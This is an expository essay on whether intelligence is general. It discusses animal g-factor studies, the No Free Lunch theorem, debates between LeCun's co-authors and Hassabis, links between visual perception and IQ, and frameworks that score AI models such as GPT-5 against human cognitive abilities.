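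Early humans rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution can't have given them knowledge of aircraft or submarines. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it gave them the ability to learn about domains they weren't born understanding. They recommend judging generality by how much something learns rather than by how much it knows.

The argument shows that people reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes, but not how many such abilities there are. An engineer designing a submarine draws on her sense of space, her arithmetic, her language and her patience with failed attempts. A dozen reusable abilities would explain her success as well as a single one. She also relies on what thousands of other people found out before her, so humans as a species can do a far wider range of things than any one person can.

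### Routes and maps

The supplement illustrates shared cognitive work with two women who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns for each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but she struggles when she has to go somewhere new. Beth spends longer planning each journey, but she can reach any address, avoid rush-hour traffic, and use what she knows to lay out the streets of another town.

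To travel between any two of twenty places, Alice would need to learn 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 routes, even if each route worked in both directions. Beth needs one map with twenty marks on it. When a new shop opens, Alice has to learn twenty more routes, while Beth only has to add one mark.

All of this happens within one domain, though. A map of the town won't help Beth cook. The example supports a general capacity only if some kinds of learning carry over between domains as the map carries over between journeys. Yudkowsky and Soares think some do, and write of "mental gears" that people adapt to many different situations. Working backwards from a goal is a plausible candidate, since it helps with planning both a journey and a dinner.

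They admit that they can't explain how this works. Nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and they have no way to quantify challenges and environments, which they would need to turn their informal description into a definition. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent's results without explaining what produces them, so it doesn't supply the missing theory.

Machines offer some evidence that one method can serve several domains. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts, let alone Go. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo later broke records in chess, and the same approach did well at Atari video games. This is a more general training method, but a network that has learned Go this way hasn't learned any chess.

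### Evidence from other animals

If people have a general capacity that evolved, other species may have some of it too. Researchers have looked for it by giving the same animals several tests. If the animals that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a common factor may explain the scores, rather than a separate ability for each test. Psychologists call the corresponding factor in people *g*. The table gives some of the results Burkart and colleagues collected, with the share of the variation in scores that the common factor accounted for.

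| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | Five kinds of learning, including smells, mazes and avoiding danger | Common factor, 38% |
| 60 mice | Mazes, detours and working memory | No common factor |
| 30 rhesus macaques | Six tests of memory and relearning | Common factor, 48% |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | Eleven tests, including self-control and quantity | Common factor, and none for narrower domains |
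| 106 chimpanzees | Fifteen physical and social tests | Two factors, one of them spatial |
| 99 chimpanzees | Thirteen tests from the same set | Common factor, about half heritable |
| 68 border collies | Detours, human pointing and quantity | Common factor, 17% |
| 11 bowerbirds | Six tests, including bower maintenance | Common factor, 44% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | Six tests, including self-control | Common factor, 34% |

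The best evidence comes from mice, because researchers have checked what the factor might be. One team took 21 further measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip and reactions to stress. General activity, physical fitness and fear did not explain why some mice learned better than others. In other experiments, mice with high scores were also better at ignoring distractions and at working out by elimination what a new item meant. Training the working memory of mice raised their scores on the other tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it suggests that several kinds of learning depend on something that practice can improve.

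The two chimpanzee studies used mostly the same tests but disagree, partly because the result depends on the statistical method. In the second study, one standard analysis seemed to show no general factor, while another showed one clearly. The first team also failed to find a general factor in two-year-old children who took the same tests, so its failure to find one in chimpanzees is weak evidence that they lack it. Most of these studies are also small. Psychologists needed data on thousands of people before they largely agreed about the structure of human abilities, and studies of animals such as tamarins will not have samples that large.

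Other researchers have compared whole species. An analysis of 24 groups of primates across nine kinds of experiment found that a single ranking correctly predicted 85 per cent of the order in which they performed, with great apes at the top. Another analysis used reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception, and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, and species with larger brains tended to score higher. These results count against the view that each species has only its own set of special-purpose abilities, because we would then expect every species to be good at some things and bad at others. But a study of 99 individual primates from seven species, using 17 tasks, found no common factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that individual scores are too noisy to reveal one, which may be right but needs testing.

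In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object to the inference itself, calling general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". In sport, for example, people who run fast may also tend to jump far and throw well, but it doesn't follow that there is an organ of athletic ability. Burkart and colleagues answer that natural selection could act on the common factor even if it emerges from many interacting processes. This is a good answer about evolution, but it leaves open whether the animals have one capacity or several that work together.

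A more direct test would be to train an animal to solve a problem in one domain and see whether it can use the solution in another. Burkart and colleagues recommend comparing this ability with the common factor, and report that nobody had yet done so in rodents or primates. Without such tests, the animal studies provide little evidence about breadth, because mice that could learn only mazes and smells might still differ consistently in how well they learned them.

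### Several meanings of "general"

The animal studies also raise the question of what researchers are looking for. Buskell and Halina (2017), in *Domains of generality*, find at least five different ideas of generality in Burkart and colleagues' account. Generality can mean plasticity (an organism changing in response to its surroundings), a mind that doesn't consist of modules, reasoning, having states like beliefs, or building up skills through learning.

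These ideas apply to very different sets of organisms. Plasticity requires so little that even sea moss, a colony of tiny animals that live attached to rocks and weeds, has it. Belief-like states require more. For these, Buskell and Halina adopt the philosopher Kim Sterelny's idea of representations that track something in the world without being tied to one response. A frog that snaps at any small moving speck has a representation tied to snapping, whereas an animal that knows where a rival is, and can use this to hide, attack or steal food, has the kind Sterelny describes.

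The supposed signs of generality also don't always appear together. Buskell and Halina report that in grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour varies independently of innovation, problem-solving skill and speed, and brain size. If these were all effects of one capacity, they should appear together more often.

Burkart and colleagues think that general intelligence evolves most readily in species whose members learn from one another, because other animals' experience guides a learner towards what is useful. They accept that octopuses look like an exception, since octopuses solve problems and may recognise individuals but live alone and often meet others only to mate. Burkart and colleagues would first want to know whether octopuses are intelligent in general or just very good at a few things.

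On the main charge, they concede that the concept is hard to define, but they reject plasticity as a definition, for much the same reason that they don't count an animal's thicker autumn coat as intelligence. Their working question is whether an ability that solves one problem can also serve in a different context. For example, some birds remember where they have hidden thousands of seeds. If that memory works only for seeds, it is specialised, however impressive. This question is clearer than any of the five ideas and close to what the claim about shared cognitive work requires, but most of the animal studies don't test it directly.

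### The argument that people are specialists

People are the standard example of general intelligence, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) denies that they are general at all. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a leading researcher on neural networks. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival in the physical world, and that people mistake this for the full range of possible problems because they don't notice problems they can't conceive of.

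Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest human player ever, but ordinary computers easily beat him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. Walking across a cluttered room seems unremarkable to people but is much harder to program than chess. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, would be expected if evolution had shaped walking and seeing for a very long time and chess ability hardly at all.

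The example shows that people play chess at a low level compared with what is possible. It is weaker evidence of how many things they can learn, and Carlsen could learn many that Stockfish can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that learning something badly shouldn't count, and that people learn many things badly by the best achievable standard. The disagreement is then about whether generality requires the best possible performance, which people reach in almost nothing, or only performance good enough to be useful, which they reach in a great many things.

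### The No Free Lunch theorem

Two mathematical arguments support the claim that nothing can be truly general. One rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is roughly that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem of a given kind. A similar result holds for learning methods.

Suppose three boxes each hold a red or a blue ball. There are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. A learner opens the first two boxes and guesses the colour in the third. One learner always guesses the colour it saw in the second box, and another always guesses the opposite. Whatever the first two boxes hold, the third is red in one arrangement and blue in another. Each learner is therefore right in 4 of the 8 arrangements, and so is one that always guesses red.

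This is why Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally. With equal weights, a learner can't use what it has seen to predict what comes next, and no way of learning is better than any other.

But suppose the factory fills 90 per cent of the rows with a single colour, half of them red and half blue, and fills the rest at random. Three reds have a probability of 0.45 + 0.1/8 = 0.4625, while two reds followed by a blue have a probability of 0.1/8 = 0.0125. A learner that has seen two reds and guesses red is right 0.4625 / 0.475 = 97 per cent of the time, while one that guesses blue is right 3 per cent of the time. The theorem is still true, but it describes an average over arrangements that this factory rarely produces.

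The real world resembles the factory. Objects persist when nobody is looking, similar causes tend to have similar effects, and things close together are usually more alike than things far apart. A learner that relies on these regularities has an advantage in cooking, geology and driving alike, so the theorem doesn't rule out a general capacity in a world like ours.

The theorem does show that every learner needs assumptions, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, and that generality is always relative to some range of worlds. The world may also have structure that people can't find. For example, a computer program a few lines long can produce digits that follow a simple rule but look random to everyone who sees them, however long they look. The theorem doesn't establish how much of the world's structure people can learn, which is a factual question.

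Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited energy. A system that divides its effort among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few should do better. If Alice has a hundred hours to learn a hundred routes one by one, she can spend only an hour on each. But Beth studies the map, and each hour she spends on it helps her with every route. The argument therefore holds only if work on one task doesn't help with others, which is the point in dispute. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but point out that it can do harm when they compete for the same resources.

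Goldfeder and colleagues' practical evidence is better. AlphaFold, a program designed to predict the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a system which also had to fold laundry would match it, unless that system contained a protein specialist. This is a good reason to use a specialist for predicting protein shapes. It helps less with a problem for which no specialist exists yet, because someone must first learn enough about the problem to build one, as AlphaFold's designers did.

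### Counting what a brain can represent

The other mathematical argument concerns the number of possible functions, where a function is any rule that assigns an output to each input. Goldfeder and colleagues say that this number is unimaginably large and that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of these functions. They give no figures, but a small example shows the scale.

A grid of 100 squares, each black or white, can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A rule for sorting these pictures into "yes" and "no" has to give an answer for each one, so writing down an arbitrary rule takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits. Choi estimated that a complete description of the brain would take 10¹⁴ bits. A brain could therefore hold at most a tiny share of the possible rules, even for pictures this simple.

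This is correct, but almost all of those rules are worthless, and missing out on them matters little. They follow no pattern, so changing a single square is as likely as not to change the answer. No rule of that sort could recognise a face, since a speck of dust could make it mistake a friend for a stranger.

The count also fails to distinguish people from moths. The fraction of the rules that either brain can represent is practically zero, so the count makes both equally narrow and can't be measuring what anyone means by narrow. To show that people are specialised, one would have to count only domains that have some structure and some use, and nobody knows how to do that.

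### General and universal

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He added that brains "are in fact extremely general". Elon Musk endorsed his argument. Goldfeder and colleagues report the argument as saying that a brain is general in the way that a Turing machine is, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory.

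Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused the two. As they read him, Hassabis uses "general intelligence" for the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough resources. They think people have neither this ability nor universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. Even if the brain resembles a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

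They are right that the limits matter. With enough paper, a person could in principle carry out Stockfish's instructions by hand and beat Carlsen. But Stockfish can search 500 million positions in a second. Even at a minute per position, which is far less than a person would need, searching that many by hand would take about 950 years. Since nobody could use this ability in a lifetime, it is a poor reason for calling people general.

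Hassabis is nevertheless right about the distinction. Showing that people can't do everything doesn't show that they can't do very many things, and Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that human intelligence is universal. Much of the dispute disappears if one applies Chalmers's test and bans the word "general". Both sides agree that people learn a remarkable variety of things but can't learn everything, and that machines surpass them at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues even propose that AI research should aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't do. Such a system would be more general than a person in the ordinary sense of "general", though they refuse to use the word.

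Part of the disagreement is about how minds work and would remain however the terms were defined. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that the best way to cover many tasks is to combine specialists, and they doubt that any single system will adapt as people do. Someone who believes in a general capacity expects much of the work of learning a new domain to be the same in every domain.

### All or nothing

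Taken literally, the comparison with a Turing machine makes generality all or nothing. Given enough memory, a computer either can run any program or it can't. On this view, human minds are general and beaver minds aren't. Another mind could be faster than a human one or have a better memory, but it couldn't be more general.

The ability to run any program is the wrong place to draw the line, though it would explain why people have built submarines and whales have not built even a raft. A cheap home computer from the 1980s could run any program if it had enough memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Working out which program a new situation calls for is a different ability, and it is the one that requires learning.

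An all-or-nothing view also has trouble explaining intermediate cases. Mice learn mazes, chimpanzees learn to use tools, and AlphaGo's method learned more games than Deep Blue could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from such cases that generality comes in degrees. Some of their critics agree, but disagree with them about whether the degrees form a single scale.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept a definition of general intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but deny that general intelligence is a single quantity. They argue that there are many goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types and decide how much each type should count. For any model that gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another equally plausible model would give a very different score.

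They call human intelligence "familiar" and the intelligence of AI systems "strange". A strange intelligence has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that people don't expect. It may far surpass them at one task and fail at another that they find trivial. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles that of people, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, but being strange doesn't make an intelligence lower.

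Image classifiers, for example, can give a completely wrong label to a photograph that researchers have altered so slightly that people see no difference. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that classifiers don't understand anything. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and others, which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also make mistakes that would look just as foolish to an outsider. They see the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, and no one concludes that they lack general intelligence. One absurd error therefore shows that a system has a specific weakness, but not how capable it is overall.

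Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that people can achieve their goals in only a narrow range of places, and would fail quickly in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people outdo the whale and the falcon in these same two places. Both claims are true, because an unequipped person would drown in the deep sea, but people can build submarines. Which claim matters depends on whether the submarine counts as part of the system or as something the system's intelligence achieved. It seems fair to credit the submarine to human intelligence, since designing it was the hard part.

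Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that how much a single scale leaves out depends on how strongly abilities correlate. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divides ability into several fairly independent intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and social ones. In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, Gardner points to prodigies who excel in only one area. But he concedes that there are no comparable tests for most of his intelligences, so he doesn't know how strongly musical ability, for example, correlates with social ability, and the claim of independence doesn't have much support.

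The mouse studies suggest a compromise. One factor accounts for 38 per cent of the variation in scores, so a single number would be informative about those mice but would omit most of what distinguishes them. It would be far less informative for comparing a mouse with a chess program. Members of one species have similar brains and lives, which is a reason to expect their abilities to be correlated, but that reason does not apply to very different systems.

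### A specialist or a tool

Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as a system of systems. If they are right, the human visual system is one specialized system among many, and reasoning is another. The objection that vision is too narrow to be intelligent would then be much weaker, because everything else in the mind would be narrow too. People would differ from pigeons in having more specialized systems, or in combining them better.

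If people have a general capacity, vision is more like one of its tools. Beth reads the map with her eyes, but the map is useful for so many journeys because of what she does with it afterwards. This doesn't settle whether vision is itself intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that finding the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered scene takes intelligence, and that leaving it out would omit a large part of what most people's minds do. But they see no good reason to treat it as part of a single ability that also includes solving word puzzles. On an all-or-nothing view, by contrast, the visual system doesn't count as intelligent, and neither does the beaver, because neither can carry out arbitrary instructions.

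The pictures of a specialist and a tool can both be partly right. Burkart and colleagues describe minds as a mixture of evolved abilities and abilities that an animal built by learning. A skill that takes effort at first can become so fast and automatic with practice that it looks like an instinct. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool without thinking about it, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. Even face recognition, a standard example of a built-in ability, depends partly on experience.

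Speed and automatic operation, two of Fodor's signs of a module, are therefore poor evidence that a skill evolved for its present use. Reading is the clearest example in human vision. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved an ability specifically for reading, yet people who have learned to read can't look at a printed word in their own language without reading it.

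## Perception as a component of general ability in people and machines

The animal studies used a method from research on people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolboys who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He also tested how small a difference in pitch the boys could hear, and those who could hear smaller differences tended to be better at French. If one capacity explains both results, telling two notes apart depends partly on the same ability as learning a language.

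### How *g* is extracted

A correlation of 1 between two sets of scores means that either set predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it gives no help. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. Spearman's correlation between French and English was 0.67, so each subject accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the other. These are some of his results:

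| | English | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | 0.40 |

Suppose that each score depends on one factor common to all the tests, plus other things that affect only that test. A test's correlation with the common factor is its loading, and the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. If F, E and P are the loadings of French, English and pitch, then F × E = 0.67, F × P = 0.65 and E × P = 0.54. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the last leaves only F:

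F² = (0.67 × 0.65) / 0.54 = 0.81

The loading of French on the common factor, *g*, is therefore 0.90, so the loading of English is 0.67 / 0.90 = 0.74 and that of pitch is 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.72.

Three tests can nearly always be made to fit a single factor in this way, so a fourth is needed to check whether one factor is enough. Music correlates at 0.57 with French, so its loading is 0.57 / 0.90 = 0.63. It should then correlate at 0.63 × 0.74 = 0.47 with English and 0.63 × 0.72 = 0.45 with pitch. Spearman's figures were 0.51 and 0.40, so one factor fits fairly well but not exactly. Psychologists now use many more tests and people, and a computer finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations.

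A good fit doesn't prove that people have a single general capacity. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 equally important abilities, and each test draws on a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Every test will seem to depend on a common factor, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it. Spearman's result for pitch could therefore mean that hearing and French share a few small abilities, such as concentrating on a dull task.

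### Seeing and hearing in the hierarchy

Some psychologists thought one factor was not enough. Pothos and Widdows recount that the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities in 1938, including spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. In 1943 Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use to solve new problems with little help from prior knowledge, from crystallised ability, which includes vocabulary. Fluid ability declines with age, while crystallised ability grows. A hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specific abilities below it can accommodate all of these proposals. John Carroll worked out a detailed one in 1993.

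Psychologists later merged Carroll's hierarchy with the work of Cattell and his student John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of this Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy with *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and over 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include visual processing, auditory processing, smell, touch and the sense of one's own movement, along with fluid reasoning and short-term memory.

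This evidence supports counting perception as part of intelligence less strongly than it appears to, because "visual processing" has a special meaning here. In typical tests, people rotate a shape in their heads or work out which flat pattern would fold into a given box. Everyone who takes such a test can see the shapes, so the test measures what they can do with them, which is closer to Yudkowsky's triangular light bulb than to Gilchrist and Rock's black and white tabs. Researchers need much simpler tasks to learn whether *g* has anything to do with seeing in the ordinary sense.

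### Evidence that perception and *g* go together

Spearman thought the link between general ability and simple sensory tasks was almost perfect, and that it looked weaker because his tests were imprecise. Luck and lapses of attention add noise to any score, and noise lowers correlations. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. If two tests correlate at 0.3 and each has a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The correction is sensible, but it magnifies errors when the tests are unreliable. If each reliability were 0.25, it would give 1.2, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

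Many later studies measured inspection time, the shortest exposure a person needs to make a simple perceptual judgment reliably. In a typical version, two lines appear for a fraction of a second before a pattern covers them, and the person says which was longer. The task requires hardly any knowledge or reasoning, yet people with high IQs tend to need less time. *A Strong Interactive Link between Sensory Discriminations and Intelligence* (Melnick, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) reports that the correlations are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so inspection time accounts for between 4 and 16 per cent of the variation in IQ. Studies that extract one common factor from several sensory tests and another from several mental tests have found much higher correlations between the two factors, from 0.68 to 0.92.

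Melnick and colleagues suspected that speed was only part of the explanation. The eyes take in far more than the brain can process, so an efficient brain also has to suppress what doesn't matter. Large moving patterns usually belong to the background, as when the whole scene shifts because a person turns her head, and the visual system responds to them less. This makes the direction of a large, high-contrast pattern harder to see than that of a small one.

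Their task was to watch a patch of moving stripes and say whether the stripes were drifting left or right. In the main study the smallest patch was about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length, and the largest was four times as wide. For each size, the researchers found the exposure time at which a person was right 82 per cent of the time. They then calculated a suppression index:

suppression index = log₁₀ (time needed for the large patch) − log₁₀ (time needed for the small patch)

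Suppose Ann needs 40 milliseconds for the small patch and 80 for the large one. The large patch takes her twice as long, so her index is log₁₀ 2 = 0.30. Ben needs 25 milliseconds for the small patch and 125 for the large one, which is five times as long, so his index is 0.70. Melnick and colleagues' results suggest that Ben probably has the higher IQ.

The correlation between the index and IQ was 0.64 in a first study of 12 people, who took a short IQ test, and 0.71 in a second study of 53 people, who took a full one. A correlation of 0.71 means that the index accounts for about 50 per cent of the variation in IQ, at least three times as much as inspection time usually does. The researchers left two other people out of the second study because they had trouble with the motion task and their results were extreme.

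The index correlated more strongly with the verbal part of the IQ test (0.69) than with the part on perceptual reasoning (0.47), which suggests that the test's visual puzzles don't explain the correlation. It also doesn't seem to arise because clever people pay less attention to large patterns, since each patch appeared alone for about a tenth of a second, and the same kind of suppression occurs in the brains of anaesthetised animals. When the researchers made the stripes very faint, which removes the suppression, the index no longer correlated with IQ. That result is weak evidence by itself because only the 12 people in the first study did the faint version.

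Thirty of the participants took a further test that may help explain the link. They watched a series of faces and words and had to respond whenever an item matched the one three places earlier. Some items were lures that instead matched an item two, four or five places earlier. People with a high suppression index were better at resisting the lures but no better on the other items. Melnick and colleagues speculate that ignoring a lure and ignoring background motion involve similar computations in different parts of the brain.

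IQ was associated with a particular balance between sensitivity and suppression. People with higher IQs tended to be faster with small patches, but slower with large ones once the analysis controlled for their speed with small ones. These results therefore don't show that intelligent people have better vision.

### An attempt to repeat the result

Melnick and colleagues checked their second study by drawing 9,999 random groups of 15 people from it, and 93 per cent of the groups showed a significant correlation. This shows that a handful of unusual people didn't produce the result. But all the groups came from the same 53 people, so the check can't show what another laboratory would find.

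In 2018 the Spanish psychologists Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza tested 50 volunteers on a similar motion task and found a correlation of 0.43 with IQ. This supports the link but suggests it is much weaker, accounting for 18 per cent of the variation instead of 50. They also tested a different kind of suppression, in which a surrounding pattern makes a faint one harder to detect. An earlier study by other researchers, using another task, had reported a correlation of 0.87 between IQ and suppression of this general kind. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza found effectively no correlation (−0.09).

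The two motion studies may not conflict, because correlations from small groups vary a lot by chance. If the true correlation were 0.55, studies of about 50 people would usually report something between 0.32 and 0.72, a range that includes both results. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap between the contrast results, which count against the idea that visual suppression in general correlates with intelligence. Some simple visual tasks do seem moderately related to IQ, but 0.71 is probably an overestimate.

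### Evidence that they come apart

Recognising objects is closer to what people ordinarily mean by seeing than judging the direction of stripes is. Isabel Gauthier, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, and her colleagues have studied why some people do it better than others. In work published in 2019, they asked people to tell apart artificial objects from five new categories, so that a birdwatcher or a car enthusiast would have no advantage. People who did well with one category tended to do well with the rest. A single factor accounted for an average of 89 per cent of the variation in ability with the different categories.

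Researchers find that factor in a similar way to *g*, but the two are distinct. Gauthier's group reported that most of what performance across the categories had in common was independent of fluid intelligence. People therefore seem to differ in a fairly general ability to recognise objects, and how well someone reasons gives only a rough idea of how well they recognise objects. This ability is general within vision but narrow compared with the whole mind.

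Some people can't reliably recognise faces, even those of their friends, although their eyesight and reasoning are normal. The neurologist Oliver Sacks was one of them, and he wrote more than a dozen books. His case shows that general intelligence doesn't depend on the ability to recognise faces.

In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues published a study of which brain injuries reduce fluid intelligence. They tested 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex and compared each patient's score with an estimate of what it had been before the injury. Brain scans of healthy people had already shown that certain frontal and parietal regions (towards the front and the upper back of the brain) become active during many kinds of difficult task. Damage to these regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not.

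The early visual areas are at the back of the brain, outside the regions that Woolgar and colleagues identified. Their result therefore suggests that reasoning depends on regions that much of vision doesn't use. It doesn't suggest that those regions work without vision, because the usual tests of fluid intelligence consist of printed shapes. A patient who could no longer see the shapes would fail the test, but that wouldn't show that she could no longer reason.

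### What differences between people can't show

The correlations in these studies describe how people differ, so they can't measure the importance of an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If a hundred people each try to name twenty household objects and all of them name all twenty, their scores are identical and can't correlate with anything. A psychologist building an intelligence test would drop the task, and the calculation of *g* would then leave out the ability to name objects, even if every kind of thinking depended on it.

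Yudkowsky makes this point with pigeons. Someone who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air. She would learn little by measuring how fast each pigeon flies and how tightly it turns, then checking whether a common factor explains the scores. All healthy pigeons have wings, so wings would not explain the differences. The study might find that the best fliers were a little lighter or better fed, but she would not learn from this that a flying machine needs wings.

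He cares about the comparison between people and chimpanzees, because people can learn so many more things. He grants that *g* is some evidence for a general capacity, since a mind made entirely of unrelated abilities might not produce a common factor, but he thinks the difference between species is far better evidence. He seems to be right that correlations are the weaker evidence. A low correlation between object recognition and reasoning doesn't show that reasoning could do without the machinery of vision, and a high one doesn't show that the two are the same thing, since good nutrition in childhood might improve both.

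How closely sensory ability appears to be related to intelligence also depends on who is tested. Melnick and colleagues recruited only people with normal or corrected vision, and among those whose eyesight they measured fully, sharpness of vision had no clear relationship with IQ. Studies of old people, however, find that sensory ability accounts for differences in intelligence, perhaps because ageing damages the senses and the rest of the brain together.

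Yudkowsky's objection only partly applies to injury studies, because a stroke can take away something that all healthy people have, much as clipping a pigeon's wing would show what wings are for. Woolgar's patients are therefore better evidence about how reasoning works than any correlation among healthy adults. However, studying them does not show how people become able to reason in the first place. Vision might be important to a child learning what a box is, even if an adult can think about boxes after losing her sight.

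### Scoring machines by their components

Basic perceptual ability varies more among machines than among people. Almost every adult can name a cup in a picture, but a language model without image input can't receive the picture at all. Several recent proposals for measuring progress towards AGI therefore score perception separately.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy and give each 10 per cent of a total score, on which 100 per cent means AGI. They leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". They include vision and hearing, so they evidently regard seeing as a mental ability.

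Other researchers have proposed different weights for the same ten abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) offers an illustrative set that gives more weight to abilities with high loadings on *g* and to those that many other abilities depend on. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), with the alternative weights in the last column.

| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) | Alternative weight |
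|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| **Total with equal weights** | **27%** | **57%** | |

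Under the alternative weights, GPT-4 would score about 30 per cent and GPT-5 about 64 per cent. The order of the two models stays the same, but GPT-5 gains seven points without any change in what it can do. Visual and auditory processing together fall from 20 to 16 per cent of the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten abilities to two underlying dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither. The hierarchy comes from a century of research on people, but as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, that research doesn't determine how to weight or combine the abilities for a machine.

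### How GPT-5 lost its marks for vision

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the 10 points for visual processing into four parts. Interpreting images and videos is worth 4 points, producing them 3, visual reasoning 2, and scanning a complicated picture 1. GPT-5 got 2 points for interpreting and 2 for producing. It scored 0 on visual reasoning, which includes matching rotated shapes and working out which flat pattern won't fold into a cube. It also scored 0 on scanning, which includes finding a path to the centre of a maze.

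The same model got full marks for mathematics, including calculus. Most people would find the maze much easier than the calculus, so this is another example of Moravec's paradox. A single score can also miss large differences between abilities. In hearing, GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech but none for judging whether two made-up words rhyme or for keeping a musical beat.

These results are a year old, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zeros are for a model from 2025 and may not reflect what current models can see.

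*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much depends on the method of combining scores. GPT-5 earned 50 per cent of the marks for interpreting images, 67 per cent for producing them, and 0 per cent for each of the other two parts. With the original weights, the average is about 40 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, is close to 0, because multiplying by zero gives zero. (The published figure is 0.1, apparently because the calculation puts a tiny number in place of each zero.)

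An ordinary average, unlike a geometric mean, is based on the assumption that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues use an ordinary average but are uneasy about it. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with a total score of 90 per cent but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

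### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties and doesn't combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper defines perception as the ability "to extract and process sensory information from the environment", which is closer to the ordinary meaning of seeing than what the tests of visual processing measure.

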